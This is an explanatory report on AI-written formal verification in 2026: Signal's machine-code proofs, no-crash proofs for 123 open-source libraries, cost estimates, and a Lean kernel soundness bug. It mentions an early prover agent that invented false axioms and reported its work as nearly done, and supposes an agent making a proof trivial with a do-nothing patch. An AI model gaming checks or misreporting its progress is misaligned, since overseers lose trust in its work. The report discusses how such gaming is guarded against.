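| HMAC and HKDF | 371 | 1,025 | 2.8 |

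HMAC and HKDF have the lowest ratio because they mostly call hash functions that already have proofs. HPKE, which encrypts messages by combining several of the other algorithms, is also below average. ML-DSA, a signature method, resembles ML-KEM and reuses one of its theorems, but its ratio is nearly as high as ML-KEM's. Reuse therefore seems to save much more when new code calls verified code than when it resembles verified code.

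Long proofs can also be slow to check, and *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) warns that a sufficiently complicated proof can make the checker use vast amounts of memory. In the liblzma project, single files took hours to check and used up to 20 GB of memory. The team had agents rework the finished proofs, and most of the reworked files became at least 30% faster to check.

All the dollar figures depend on what AI companies charge. Fonseca believes that they sell tokens below cost and that prices will probably rise. The move from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 cut the cost of SymCrypt's hard proofs by a factor of 2.5, so token prices would have to rise by the same factor to cancel the gain from that one new model.

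## Signal's encryption code verified at machine-code level

The SymCrypt proofs show that cryptographic functions compute what their standards require, provided that the Rust compiler translates the source code correctly. A messaging app can still combine correct functions insecurely, for example by accepting a public key without checking it. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026), which addresses both problems. It proves that the compiled machine code of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol, provides several of the protocol's security guarantees. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe these as the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

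Signal, WhatsApp, Google Messages and Messenger use versions of the Signal protocol. AlphaProof Code is a team of AI agents for writing specifications and proofs. It shares its name with AlphaProof, the olympiad prover from 2024.

### How Signal changes its keys

Before two phones can exchange encrypted messages, they need to agree on a shared secret, even though an attacker may be reading everything they send. Signal's handshake, PQXDH, uses two methods together to create one. In the conventional method, each phone combines its own private key with the other phone's public key, and both get the same secret. Today's computers cannot feasibly compute that secret from the public keys alone, but a large quantum computer could. PQXDH therefore adds a secret from a second method, designed to resist quantum computers, so an attacker has to break both methods.

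After the handshake, a mechanism called a ratchet gives every message a new key. In simplified form, the phones start with a chain key c₀ and apply a one-way function, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. It produces a message key k₁ and the next chain key c₁, and the phones repeat this for each message:

c₀ → (k₁, c₁), c₁ → (k₂, c₂), c₂ → (k₃, c₃)

They delete the old keys as they go. An attacker who steals c₂ cannot compute k₁ or k₂ from it, so earlier messages stay secret, a property called forward secrecy.

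The same thief can compute k₃ and every later key in the chain. To stop this, the phones regularly exchange new public keys and mix a new shared secret into the chain. Later messages then become secret again after a theft, a property called post-compromise security. This only works if the thief does not interfere with the exchange, because a thief who replaces the new public keys can keep reading messages.

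The chain and the regular key exchanges make up the Double Ratchet. Signal's current Triple Ratchet adds SPQR, which mixes in secrets from a method designed to resist quantum computers.

### Symbolic and computational proofs

A theorem about secrecy has to define what an attacker can do. Chaudhuri and colleagues used two kinds of definition. The symbolic kind treats cryptography as perfect and limits the attacker to a fixed list of rules. The Lean code below is a symbolic definition far simpler than a real protocol needs.

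```
inductive Msg where
  | text (n : Nat)
  | key (n : Nat)
  | enc (k : Nat) (m : Msg)

inductive Knows (seen : List Msg) : Msg → Prop where
  | saw {m : Msg} : m ∈ seen → Knows seen m
  | decrypt {k : Nat} {m : Msg} :
      Knows seen (.enc k m) → Knows seen (.key k) → Knows seen m

theorem only_ciphertext {m : Msg}
    (h : Knows [.enc 1 (.text 7)] m) : m = .enc 1 (.text 7) := by
  induction h with
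  | saw h => simpa using h
  | decrypt _ _ _ ih => cases ih
```

A message here is a text, a key, or another message encrypted under a numbered key. The attacker knows every message they have seen, and can decrypt an encrypted message if they also know its key. According to the theorem, an attacker who has seen only text 7 encrypted under key 1 never learns anything except that encrypted message. The proof treats this claim like a loop invariant. It holds for what the attacker has seen, and decryption cannot break it because the attacker never gets a key.

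The computational kind of definition is closer to reality. Messages and keys are strings of bits, and the attacker can run any algorithm within some limit on time. Perfect secrecy is then impossible because the attacker can guess. If a key has 256 bits and the attacker tries 2^80 of them, the chance of hitting the right one is

2^80 / 2^256 = 2^−176

A computational theorem therefore puts a limit on the attacker's chance of success. The proof usually shows that anyone who could break the protocol could also break one of the cryptographic functions inside it, which experts assume is infeasible. The proof can also rule out partial leaks, such as the attacker learning one bit of a message, which the toy model cannot express.

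EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the team's computational proofs cover confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security for the handshake and ratchet together, but only against conventional computers. A symbolic proof shows that the handshake stays secret against a quantum attacker. A symbolic model can represent such an attacker by adding a rule that derives a private key from its public key.

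The result for SPQR is weaker. According to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena* (2026), the team proved only that the Triple Ratchet is no weaker than the Double Ratchet. Signal added SPQR to restore secrecy against a quantum attacker after a theft, but the team did not prove that it does so.

### Four stages from security goals to an accepted proof

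AlphaProof Code starts with the specification, which an agent drafts in Lean under human guidance. Antipov (2026) reports in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* that both Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 contributed at this stage. Human experts reviewed every specification. They settled on an attacker who controls the network and the servers, and may steal long-term keys or everything stored on one party's side.

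The second ingredient is a machine model for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM architecture. It defines what each instruction does. For example, `add x0, x1, x2` puts the sum of registers x1 and x2 into x0 and drops anything that does not fit in 64 bits. The model lets the team state theorems about the compiled file itself, which contains about 560 KB of code, or 140,000 instructions.

Verifying the machine code removes the compiler from the trusted base but makes the proof harder. Machine code has nothing like Rust's ownership rules, which simplified the SymCrypt proofs. An instruction that writes to memory can write to any address the program may use, so a proof has to show that it does not overwrite data such as a stored key.

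In the third stage, prover agents running on Gemini Carbon write the proofs on their own. They produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean, and nobody on the team wrote a line of proof by hand. (The summary attached to the announcement by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, gives "over three million lines", but the paper's count is 6.5 million.)

A gatekeeper accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel confirms that it proves the approved specification, so an agent cannot succeed by proving a weaker, easier theorem. This check is necessary because the agent in the early version of CryptoProver invented false axioms and reported the work as nearly complete.

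### What the verified program includes

The verified file is libsignal-cli, a small command-line program that the team built around version 0.105.4 of libsignal and compiled for Linux with the standard Rust compiler. It sets up sessions between two people and exchanges their messages. Unlike the liblzma team, this team did not have to rewrite the library to suit its tools. However, people do not use this program to chat, and Signal's Android and iOS apps contain other compiled versions of the library. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that the team expects the results to apply to the apps only if they run the protocol code unchanged.

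Key generation is outside the proof. If a phone chose its private keys predictably, an attacker could guess them and read the messages without contradicting any of the theorems. The proof also assumes that the basic cryptographic functions behave as specified, and does not check the instructions that implement them. CryptoProver's proofs about Signal's curve library cover some of this gap, but they are written in Verus and concern Rust source code, so someone would have to redo or translate them before they could support a Lean theorem about machine code.

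The machine-code theorems assume that each person uses one device and that both already hold each other's genuine identity keys. The second assumption excludes an attacker who impersonates a contact the first time two people talk. The theorems also don't cover group chats, side channels such as timing, other secrets in memory, or sealed sender, which hides who sent a message. Antipov mentions a known attack outside this scope, in which someone links their own device to a victim's account and reads the chats without breaking any cryptography.

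### Putting two old bugs back

To test whether its specifications could detect real mistakes, the team used an isolated copy of libsignal to reintroduce two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed long ago. One made the library save an insecure session state, and the other broke the check of a public key when two parties reconnected. AlphaProof Code proved that each faulty version violates a security theorem.

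Proving a faulty version insecure is stronger evidence than failing to prove it secure. The agents might have failed only because the proof was too hard for them, but a proof of insecurity has to establish that an attack exists. In the toy model, suppose a bug makes the program send key 1 over the network along with the encrypted text. The attacker can then apply `decrypt` to obtain text 7. Lean can check this short derivation like any other proof.

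The test covers only two bugs, which the team chose and already understood. Both faulty versions violated symbolic theorems, according to EconoTimes, so the test does not directly show how well the computational specifications detect errors. A harder test would have outsiders plant bugs that the specification writers had never seen.

The team found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of libsignal it verified. It did find 15 gaps and errors in an earlier academic analysis of the Double Ratchet. These mistakes did not affect Signal's code, but they suggest that security proofs on paper also benefit from machine checking.

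### Labour and computing costs

Five people completed the proofs in four weeks. If all five worked full time, that is 20 person-weeks, or about 0.4 person-years, which would cost about $53,000 at seL4's average of $139,000 per person-year. Researchers at Google presumably earn more. The four weeks may also exclude some of the work of developing AlphaProof Code, since the paper has nine authors.

Antipov notes that Google DeepMind has not disclosed what the experiment cost. Google told WIRED that the method requires a lot of computing. Earlier projects give a very rough idea of the cost. The Fermat proof cost about 2.3 cents per line in output tokens, and SymCrypt's proofs roughly 40 cents per line.

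6.5 million lines × $0.023 = $150,000
6.5 million lines × $0.40 = $2.6 million

Those projects used other models and methods, so the true cost could lie outside this range. But even $150,000 is nearly three times the estimated cost of the labour, so most of the money for Signal probably went on computing. For SymCrypt, by contrast, a few days of human review were a large part of the cost of each new algorithm.

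The proof is also long for the amount of code, at about 46 lines per machine instruction. SymCrypt has 7.5 lines of proof per line of Rust, and one line of Rust often compiles to several instructions. If the average were five, the Signal proof would have about 230 lines per line of source code, or about 30 times SymCrypt's ratio. Some of the extra length presumably comes from working with machine code, and some from proving the security of a whole protocol as well as the correctness of its functions.

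Chaudhuri, the paper's first author, told WIRED that the method is still a long way from scaling to all the world's software.

### 250 lines of proof for each trusted line

The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that a reader has to trust. About 18,000 of these are specifications and definitions, and about 8,000 describe the behaviour of machine code.

6,500,000 / 26,000 = 250

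For every trusted line, there are 250 lines of proof that people can leave the kernel to check. A commenter on Schneier's (2026) blog post *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* asks who will read six million lines, when a paperback has about 10,000. The whole proof would fill 650 paperbacks, of which the trusted lines would take up fewer than three. A line of Lean does take much longer to read than a line of a novel.

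A higher ratio does not mean a better proof. If a fifth of the Signal proof were copies, as in the Fermat proof, deleting them would reduce the ratio to 200 without weakening any theorem. Cutting an important condition from the specification could raise the ratio while making the result less useful.

The ratio also depends on what people count as trusted. Dividing only by the 18,000 lines of specifications and definitions gives about 360 for Signal. The same calculation gives 44 for SymCrypt and 41 for seL4. Signal's figure is higher partly because its proof goes down to machine code. AI-written proofs can also be wordy, and the line counts alone don't show how much each factor contributes.

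Mistakes in the trusted lines can be hard to see. Suppose somebody forgets the `decrypt` rule in the toy model. The attacker then knows only the messages they have seen, and Lean will accept a proof that text 7 stays secret even when the attacker has both the encrypted text and its key. The remaining lines are all correct, so a reviewer has to notice that a rule is missing. In a real specification, the missing rule might be the one that lets an attacker resend an old message. A mistake in the machine model can do similar damage.

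At a careful 100 lines an hour, one person would need 260 hours to read the 26,000 trusted lines. Five people work about 800 hours in four weeks, so a project of that size has time for this review. But after the proofs were finished, agents audited them and marked about 1% of the codebase for a second look by a human. If that means 1% of all the Lean code, it comes to 65,000 lines, which would take another 650 hours at the same pace. The team probably read many of those lines faster or less thoroughly.

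A larger program does not necessarily need a proportionally longer specification. The 8,000 lines about machine code can be reused for other AArch64 programs, with additions for any new instructions, but x86 and RISC-V would each need their own model. The statement that an attacker cannot read a message does not have to mention how the program stores its sessions, so more complicated storage may lengthen the proof without changing the statement.

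New features change what the program must guarantee. For group chats, someone must decide whether a new member may read old messages and when a former member loses access. If a user has several devices, the specification has to define which ones count as the recipient and what happens when one is stolen. Backups would add another place where messages are allowed to exist. Somebody has to write these rules, and reviewers have to check each one individually and for consistency with the others.

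If a program had ten times as much code and its specifications grew in proportion, while the machine model stayed the same size, reviewers would have to read 180,000 lines of specifications and 8,000 lines of machine model. At 100 lines an hour, that would take one person 1,880 hours, or about a working year. This estimate may be too high if the extra code adds few new guarantees, and too low if the guarantees interact. If AI proofs follow the quadratic pattern that Matichuk and colleagues found in Isabelle, the proof would grow faster than the specifications, and computing costs would rise faster than the number of lines to review. Cheaper tokens could offset the rise in computing costs, but they would not reduce the time people need to read the specifications.

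## No-crash proofs for 123 open-source libraries

The Signal proof covers one program, with detailed specifications of what that program should protect. In October 2026 Anthropic published a project with the company Theorem that covers 123 libraries but proves only that the tested code in each does not crash on any input below a certain size. The same goal can apply to a JSON parser and an image decoder, so nobody had to work out what each library should compute.

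The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously tests open-source software on generated inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project proved the no-crash property for 239 test entry points in a few weeks. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

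A fuzz test is a short function, called the entry point, that passes an input to a library. A tool called a fuzzer runs the function repeatedly on inputs it generates, and a crash reveals a bug. In the made-up C function below, the first four bytes of the input give a length n, and `parse` should read the next n bytes.

```
void test_one_input(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    if (size < 4) return;
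    uint32_t n = read_u32(data);
    if (n + 4 > size) return;
    parse(data + 4, n);
}
```

The second `if` should reject any input shorter than its declared length. But n is a 32-bit number, so n + 4 wraps round to 0 when n = 4,294,967,292. The check then passes, and `parse` reads far past the end of the input. Only the four largest values of n cause this, and a fuzzer that chose the four bytes at random would hit one of them about once in a billion tries. Real fuzzers try extreme values on purpose and might find this bug quickly, but they can go years without finding a bug that needs several unusual conditions at once.

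The theorem replaces the generated inputs with all inputs. In Rocq, a simplified statement would look like this:

```
Theorem no_crash : forall input : list byte,
  length input < 64 * 2^20 ->
  exits_normally program input.
```

Here `program` is the compiled file, byte for byte. `exits_normally` means the modelled processor, started on this input, reaches a normal exit without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Even with the 64 MB limit, the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

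The no-crash proofs largely avoid Galois's objection that most software has no clean specification. The maintainers of these libraries had already written fuzz tests, and Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcome of each test into a property to prove. A reviewer has to understand the machine model and the definition of a normal exit once, and then only has to read a short test function for each entry point.

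### From a stuck proof to a patch

In the example, the proof has to show that `parse` stays inside the input, which requires n ≤ size − 4. The program's check guarantees only that the wrapped value of n + 4 is at most `size`. The first fact doesn't follow from the second, so the proof gets stuck. An agent that looks for the reason can find n = 4,294,967,292, build an input from it and watch the program crash. It can then change the check to

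`if (n > size - 4) return;`

This subtraction can't wrap, because `size` is at least 4 by that point. The missing fact follows immediately, and the agent continues the proof until it gets stuck again or finishes.

Claude patched the bugs it found in the libraries and then proved that the corrected code does not crash. Anthropic reports that some of these bugs had gone undetected for years.

A stuck proof may mean that the code has a bug, or only that the invariant is too weak, as one was for liblzma. Until an agent finds a crashing input, which confirms a bug, or finishes the proof, which rules out crashes, it has to judge whether to keep working on the proof or start looking for a crash.

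The theorem also gives little protection against a bad patch. If an agent replaced the faulty check with a plain `return`, the function would reject every input and the no-crash proof would become trivial. A less obvious patch might reject only some valid files. The library's ordinary tests may catch such a change, but somebody should still read the patch.

According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no code changes, the specifications for targets it could not prove, and trusted components it had not released before. This leaves out the proofs for patched libraries, perhaps because a published patch would point attackers to a bug that users still have. The targets without proofs matter for any estimate of cost because they show that Anthropic could not verify every program it attempted.

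### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem does not constrain the program's output, so a JSON parser that turned every 7 into an 8 would pass, as would an encryption library that sent its keys to the wrong place without crashing. The guarantee also covers only code that the 239 entry points reach, and a library may have functions that no fuzz test calls.

The model also limits what the proofs cover. It describes a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, running on a RISC-V processor with a modelled version of Linux. The proofs therefore don't cover bugs where two threads corrupt each other's data, or bugs that need an input of more than 64 MB, such as a length that overflows a signed 32-bit number at 2 GB.

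Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, writes that people mean many different things when they call software formally verified, and that such software can still have bugs. The theorems for these 123 libraries, for example, rule out one family of failures, but someone who hears that Claude "verified" the libraries might think they are correct. Ruling out these failures is important because attackers can often use memory errors to take over a program, but SymCrypt's proofs establish far more about each function.

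The project also included an experiment with seven planted bugs. If a planted bug can crash the program within the model, then the no-crash statement is false, and an accepted proof of it would expose a mistake in the statement, the machine model or Rocq. The experiment can also show whether the agents recognise a real bug when a proof gets stuck. Seven bugs are more than the two in the Signal test but still a small sample, whatever the outcome. A method that catches each such bug with a probability of 65% would catch all seven about 5% of the time:

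0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05

Even a perfect score would therefore be compatible with a method that misses a third of similar bugs.

### x86 and glibc

The project used RISC-V, although few people run these libraries on it. Its small, regular set of instructions makes it easier to model than the x86 processors in most PCs and servers. The project also used musl, a compact version of the C standard library, while most Linux systems use the larger glibc. The proofs cover static programs, which contain all their library code in one file, but programs on most Linux systems usually load glibc from a separate file when they start.

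*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt to bring formal verification closer to ordinary computers by working on x86 binaries. Zellic, which sells security services, and its partner V12 began the work in mid-September 2026 and published a first result on 30 October.

| | Anthropic and Theorem | Zellic and V12 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | RISC-V | 64-bit x86 |
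| C library | musl | glibc |
| Proof assistant | Rocq | Lean |
| Linking and threads | Static, single-threaded | Static, single-threaded |
| Full runs covered | 239 entry points | One program |
| Guarantee | Exits normally | Ends in a specified way if it reaches `main` |

Much of the extra difficulty comes from code that runs before `main`, the function where the programmer's own code begins. On x86 with glibc, a plain C program tends to execute about ten times as many distinct instructions before reaching `main` as it does on RISC-V with musl. During start-up, glibc calls `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text. In musl, compiled for RISC-V, this function has 14 instructions and 4 branches. The glibc version used on Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, and it uses special instructions that handle many bytes at once.

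glibc chooses among several versions of such functions according to the processor. Zellic's theorem therefore assumes the exact processor model of its development machine. It also assumes, among other things, that Linux never refuses certain requests for memory and that nothing outside interferes with the process. A distributor that wanted to cover all its users would need proofs for the other versions too, though it could reuse each of them in many programs.

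Leip explains that the theorem also allows the program to crash or get stuck during start-up, provided that it stays within limits on what it writes. The theorem alone could therefore hold for a program that never reached `main`. One successful run shows that the program can reach `main`, but it doesn't rule out an occasional crash at start-up. The RISC-V theorems are stronger here because they require a normal exit.

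Zellic believes this is the first published proof to cover complete runs of a static x86 program with glibc. It shows that the approach can work on the processors people use, but one program is little basis for estimating what 239 would cost. Chaudhuri and colleagues had similar success on ARM, the other common processor family, with a far more demanding specification.

### A billion lines written and 180 million kept

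Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, measures the project by the number of lines in the accepted proofs. Keles's figure of a billion lines of Rocq also includes lines that did not end up in an accepted proof, so Claude wrote between five and six lines for every line it kept. If "a few weeks" means four, Claude produced about as many accepted lines each day as the whole Signal proof contains.

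Most of the more detailed figures on costs and trends come from secondary accounts of the project, so they are best read as approximate. One concerns cJSON, a small C library that reads and writes JSON, a common text format for data. The proof for one cJSON entry point has 630,000 lines for 391 lines of code:

630,000 / 391 ≈ 1,600

This proof-to-code ratio is about three times that of liblzma's main decoder function and 70 times that of seL4. But only about a tenth of the proof concerns cJSON itself, and counting only that part, the ratio is about 160. The rest presumably covers the other code in the static program, such as the start-up code and the C library's memory and text functions.

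The average entry point has about 750,000 accepted lines, only a fifth more than tiny cJSON. If every proof needed as many lines for its surroundings as cJSON's did, those lines would make up about 136 million of the 180 million:

239 × 567,000 ≈ 136 million

Most of the text would then consist of repeated proofs about the same few pieces of software. The estimate is based on one library, and the 180 million lines may already count some shared material only once. Still, the estimate is consistent with the duplication in the Fermat proof.

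Line counts also allow a rough cost estimate. At the Fermat rate of 2.3 cents per line, the accepted proofs would cost about $4.1 million, or $17,000 per entry point. Counting every line that Claude wrote would raise the total to $23 million. SymCrypt's rate of 40 cents per line is probably too high here, since it would put the cJSON entry point alone at about $250,000, more than the $220,000 estimated for OpenSSL, a far larger library.

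### Thirty minutes to several hours to check a proof

Checking one of these proofs takes between 30 minutes and several hours. If the average were three hours, one machine could check all 239 in about a month. Renting the machine at $4 an hour would cost less than $3,000, so anyone who takes up Anthropic's invitation to verify the results independently could afford it.

The delay is a bigger problem for developers, who may change a library several times a day and expect their automatic tests to finish in minutes. A check that takes several hours would have to run overnight or before a release. Developers can learn something from a fuzz test however briefly they run it, but an unfinished proof check gives no guarantee.

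The proof also has to be updated whenever the compiled file changes, because the theorem is about that file's exact bytes. A new line near the start of the program can move everything after it to new addresses, and a new version of the compiler can rearrange the code even if the source is the same. The amount of work depends on how the proof refers to the code. If its lemmas describe each function without fixed addresses, a tool may be able to adjust most of them automatically. Otherwise an agent may have to repair a large part of the proof, even when the change didn't affect the program's behaviour.

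### How fast proof is getting cheaper

Claims about the falling cost of proof have seldom been based on measurements. *please measure verification burden*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes project managers in verification companies for relying on anecdotes and enormous margins of error. It considers measuring the effort behind an AI-written proof in tool calls, computing operations, elapsed time or lines of code, but prefers tokens for most purposes. The Anthropic and Theorem project offers three measurements, which are better than anecdotes but have serious weaknesses.

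On 36 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used about 40% fewer tokens than Claude Opus 5. If both models cost the same per token, a proof that cost $100 with the older model would cost about $60 with the newer one. If the newer model costs more per token, the saving is smaller.

An average over 36 tasks can depend heavily on a few of them, because hard proofs use far more tokens than easy ones. Suppose 35 tasks need one million tokens each and the last needs 35 million, for a total of 70 million. If the new model saves 80% on the last task and nothing on the others, it saves 28 million tokens, or exactly 40%. For most users of that model, the price of a proof would not have changed. The median saving per task would show whether something like this happened. The average also depends on how the comparison treats tasks that only one model can finish.

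Theorem's own estimate is more dramatic, with performance doubling every two months across seven models. If performance means proofs per dollar, each doubling halves the price of a proof. If it means the size of the program a model can verify, the effect on price is harder to work out, because proof length may grow faster than program size.

Seven points are few for a growth curve. If the models appeared over a year, doubling every two months means six doublings, or a 64-fold improvement. A factor-of-two error at one end would change that to five or seven doublings, putting the doubling time between 1.7 and 2.4 months. If the models appeared within six months, the same error would give a range of 1.5 to 3 months. Newer models may also have been trained on more Rocq proofs or had better tools, so it is difficult to say what caused the improvement.

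The comparison of the two Opus models allows a rough check. A saving of 40% makes proof 1/0.6 = 1.67 times as efficient, which is 0.74 of a doubling. For a gap of t months between the two models, the doubling time is

t / log₂(1.67) ≈ t / 0.74

A gap of six weeks gives a doubling time of two months, in line with Theorem's figure. A gap of four months would give a doubling time of 5.4 months. In SymCrypt, the step from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 cut the cost of seven hard proofs by 60%, or 1.3 doublings. Together, the two steps would reduce the cost of a proof to about a quarter, but they were measured on different tasks in different proof assistants. There is good evidence that the cost is falling rapidly, but not enough to estimate the rate reliably.

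Theorem also has a commercial interest in a steep curve. Huge Magazine (2026) reports that the company is training models to make program verification 10,000 times faster. The magazine's example is a task that shrinks from a week to an hour, which is only about 40 times faster for a 40-hour week. At 10,000 times the speed, the task would take about 14 seconds. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, because it sells both models in the comparison. Neither interest makes the measurements wrong, but an outside group should repeat them on tasks the companies did not choose.

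In the third measurement, sharing work saved 17%, which is surprisingly little. If the parts that surround each library make up three quarters of all the proof text, proving them only once should save up to 75% of the lines. Lines may be a poor guide to cost, because an agent can copy an old proof for very few tokens. The agents may also have had a common stock of lemmas from the start, so that the 17% measures only what further sharing added. Or the lemmas may be hard to move from one compiled file to another. Only this last explanation would mean that reuse can't lower future costs by much.

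### OpenSSL for $14 per package

Reuse looks far more powerful if many programs can benefit from one proof. OpenSSL, a library for encrypted internet connections, would cost about $220,000 to verify in this way, and some 16,000 software packages depend on it:

$220,000 / 16,000 ≈ $14 per package

No single package's developers would pay $220,000, but $14 is less than the cost of ten minutes of a programmer's time.

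The division is correct, but a package doesn't get a no-crash guarantee for its $14. The theorem for a fuzz test covers one complete program, made up of the test function and the library, and a web server that uses OpenSSL is a different program. The server's proof could reuse lemmas about individual functions. In the earlier example, one such lemma might be that `parse` never reads outside its n bytes, provided that the caller actually has n bytes to pass. OpenSSL's proof would establish such lemmas once, but each of the 16,000 packages would still have to prove that its own calls meet the lemmas' conditions. The bug in the example was a call that didn't, so the program would have crashed even with a verified `parse`.

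The $14 is therefore a package's share of the cost of one library. The full cost also includes the proof of the package's own code and its share of every other library it uses. In a small program that relies on popular libraries, those libraries could account for most of the code but very little of the cost. If a specialised library had only three users, each would have to pay a third of its cost.

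For OpenSSL, the cost per package stays low even with upkeep. If there is a new release every month and each repair costs a tenth of the original proof, upkeep costs $264,000 a year, or $16.50 per package. This per-package figure holds only if the packages use the same compiled version, and a statically linked program may contain its own copy with different settings.

Nix, a package manager, is a convenient test case because it records exactly which version and build of each dependency a package uses. Extending this kind of verification to its more than 100,000 packages would cost a projected $134 million, about 600 times the estimate for OpenSSL but less than $1,340 per package. For comparison, the original seL4 project cost about $3.1 million for a single kernel, though it proved a much stronger theorem.

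The projection is most vulnerable to the hardest programs. In Aleph's January run on PutnamBench, the last 31 proofs cost about 15 times as much each as the first 500. If 5% of the Nix packages cost 15 times the projected average and the rest cost what the projection assumes, the total becomes

(0.95 + 0.05 × 15) × $134 million ≈ $228 million

Some packages may be impossible to finish for now, however much money is spent, as some of the project's own targets were. Many others use several threads, start other programs, or are written in languages such as Python, whose interpreter the proof would also have to cover. Most Nix users also have x86 or ARM processors, and proofs for those would have to start from a different machine model and different compiled code.

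These problems could multiply the $134 million several times over, though the total would fall if proofs keep getting cheaper. A large company or a government could afford even $1 billion. The resulting programs wouldn't crash on the inputs covered, but proving that any of them does its job would still require a separate specification.

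## The 2026 Lean kernel bug and how AI-written proofs are checked

Every result so far depends on a proof assistant's kernel rejecting invalid proofs. A soundness bug is a mistake that makes the kernel accept one. A single line of Lean shows how much damage this can do:

```
theorem anything (h : False) (P : Prop) : P := h.elim
```

`False` is a statement that has no valid proof. A standard rule of logic turns a proof of `False` into a proof of any statement P. The rule is harmless as long as nobody can prove `False`, but in July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted such a proof.

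### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and extensive testing has found no exception.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean, and the kernel accepted it. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` three days later, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

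The bug was in how the kernel handled a complicated kind of data type. For such a type, the kernel builds a simpler helper definition and checks that. Some parts of the original could drop out before the check, so an invalid part could go unnoticed. De Moura describes this as a programming mistake, not a hole in Lean's logic. One good reason to trust the logic is a 1997 paper, cited by Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, that translates a closely related logic into standard set theory with some extra axioms, and back.

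Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, a record of the vulnerability, lists every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as affected. The first stable version came out in September 2023, so the bug probably went unnoticed for almost three years.

De Moura names no accepted result that depended on the bug, and a proof is unlikely to have used it by accident. In an ordinary definition, another part of Lean catches the invalid argument before it reaches the kernel. Kumar's disproof bypassed this check with a metaprogram, which is code that runs inside Lean and can send definitions straight to the kernel. People can also recheck old proofs with the repaired kernel. For example, the Fermat agents used Lean 4.30, which had the bug, and Anthropic later moved their proof to 4.33, which has the fix.

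The disproof also passed nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. nanoda didn't have the same bug, but Kumar used a week-old version that had a different bug, and the disproof exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

AI found several other soundness bugs that summer. Lean (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding one a week earlier, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI searched the kernel with the company's internal models. One bug arose because the kernel saved time by storing the results of earlier comparisons, so its answer to a question could depend on what it had compared before. The Lean 4.33.1 release notes (Lean, 2026) say that an OpenAI agent built two exploits from this bug and that nanoda rejected both. However, nanoda accepted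 a bogus proof based on another bug.

### What "checked in Lean" establishes

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, about 45% of them with Lean code. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, uses them to explain what readers should ask about such code:

1. Does the Lean statement mean the same as the theorem in the paper?
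2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it really prove that statement?
4. Does it rely on a bug in the kernel?

The first question needs a human reader. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : Nat, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean still accepts the definition, because defining a statement doesn't require proving it. A prover could never validly prove this one, so somebody would probably notice the mistake. A statement that is too easy is more dangerous, because its proof succeeds and the mistake may go unnoticed.

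Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 (13%) whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed the code covered every main theorem. The three papers it withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code.

Sometimes reading the statement is itself a large job. The company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem in algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked the hardest definitions carefully, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This evidence is reasonable because many wrong definitions would make the classification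 false, but some mistakes could turn the statement into a different theorem that is also true.

Even when the statement proved in Lean matches the one in the paper, the paper's proof may be wrong. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not follow the written one. The Lean proof establishes the theorem on its own, so the mismatch doesn't put the result in doubt. But a mathematician who wants to reuse a step of the written argument can't assume that Lean has checked that step.

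Compiling is usually simple, but Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 500 GB. He also ran the code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

Software can largely answer the last two questions. By mid-November nobody had systematically used it this way on the OpenAI papers, although Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures. For now, "checked in Lean" therefore means different things for different papers in the collection, and more than half have no Lean code.

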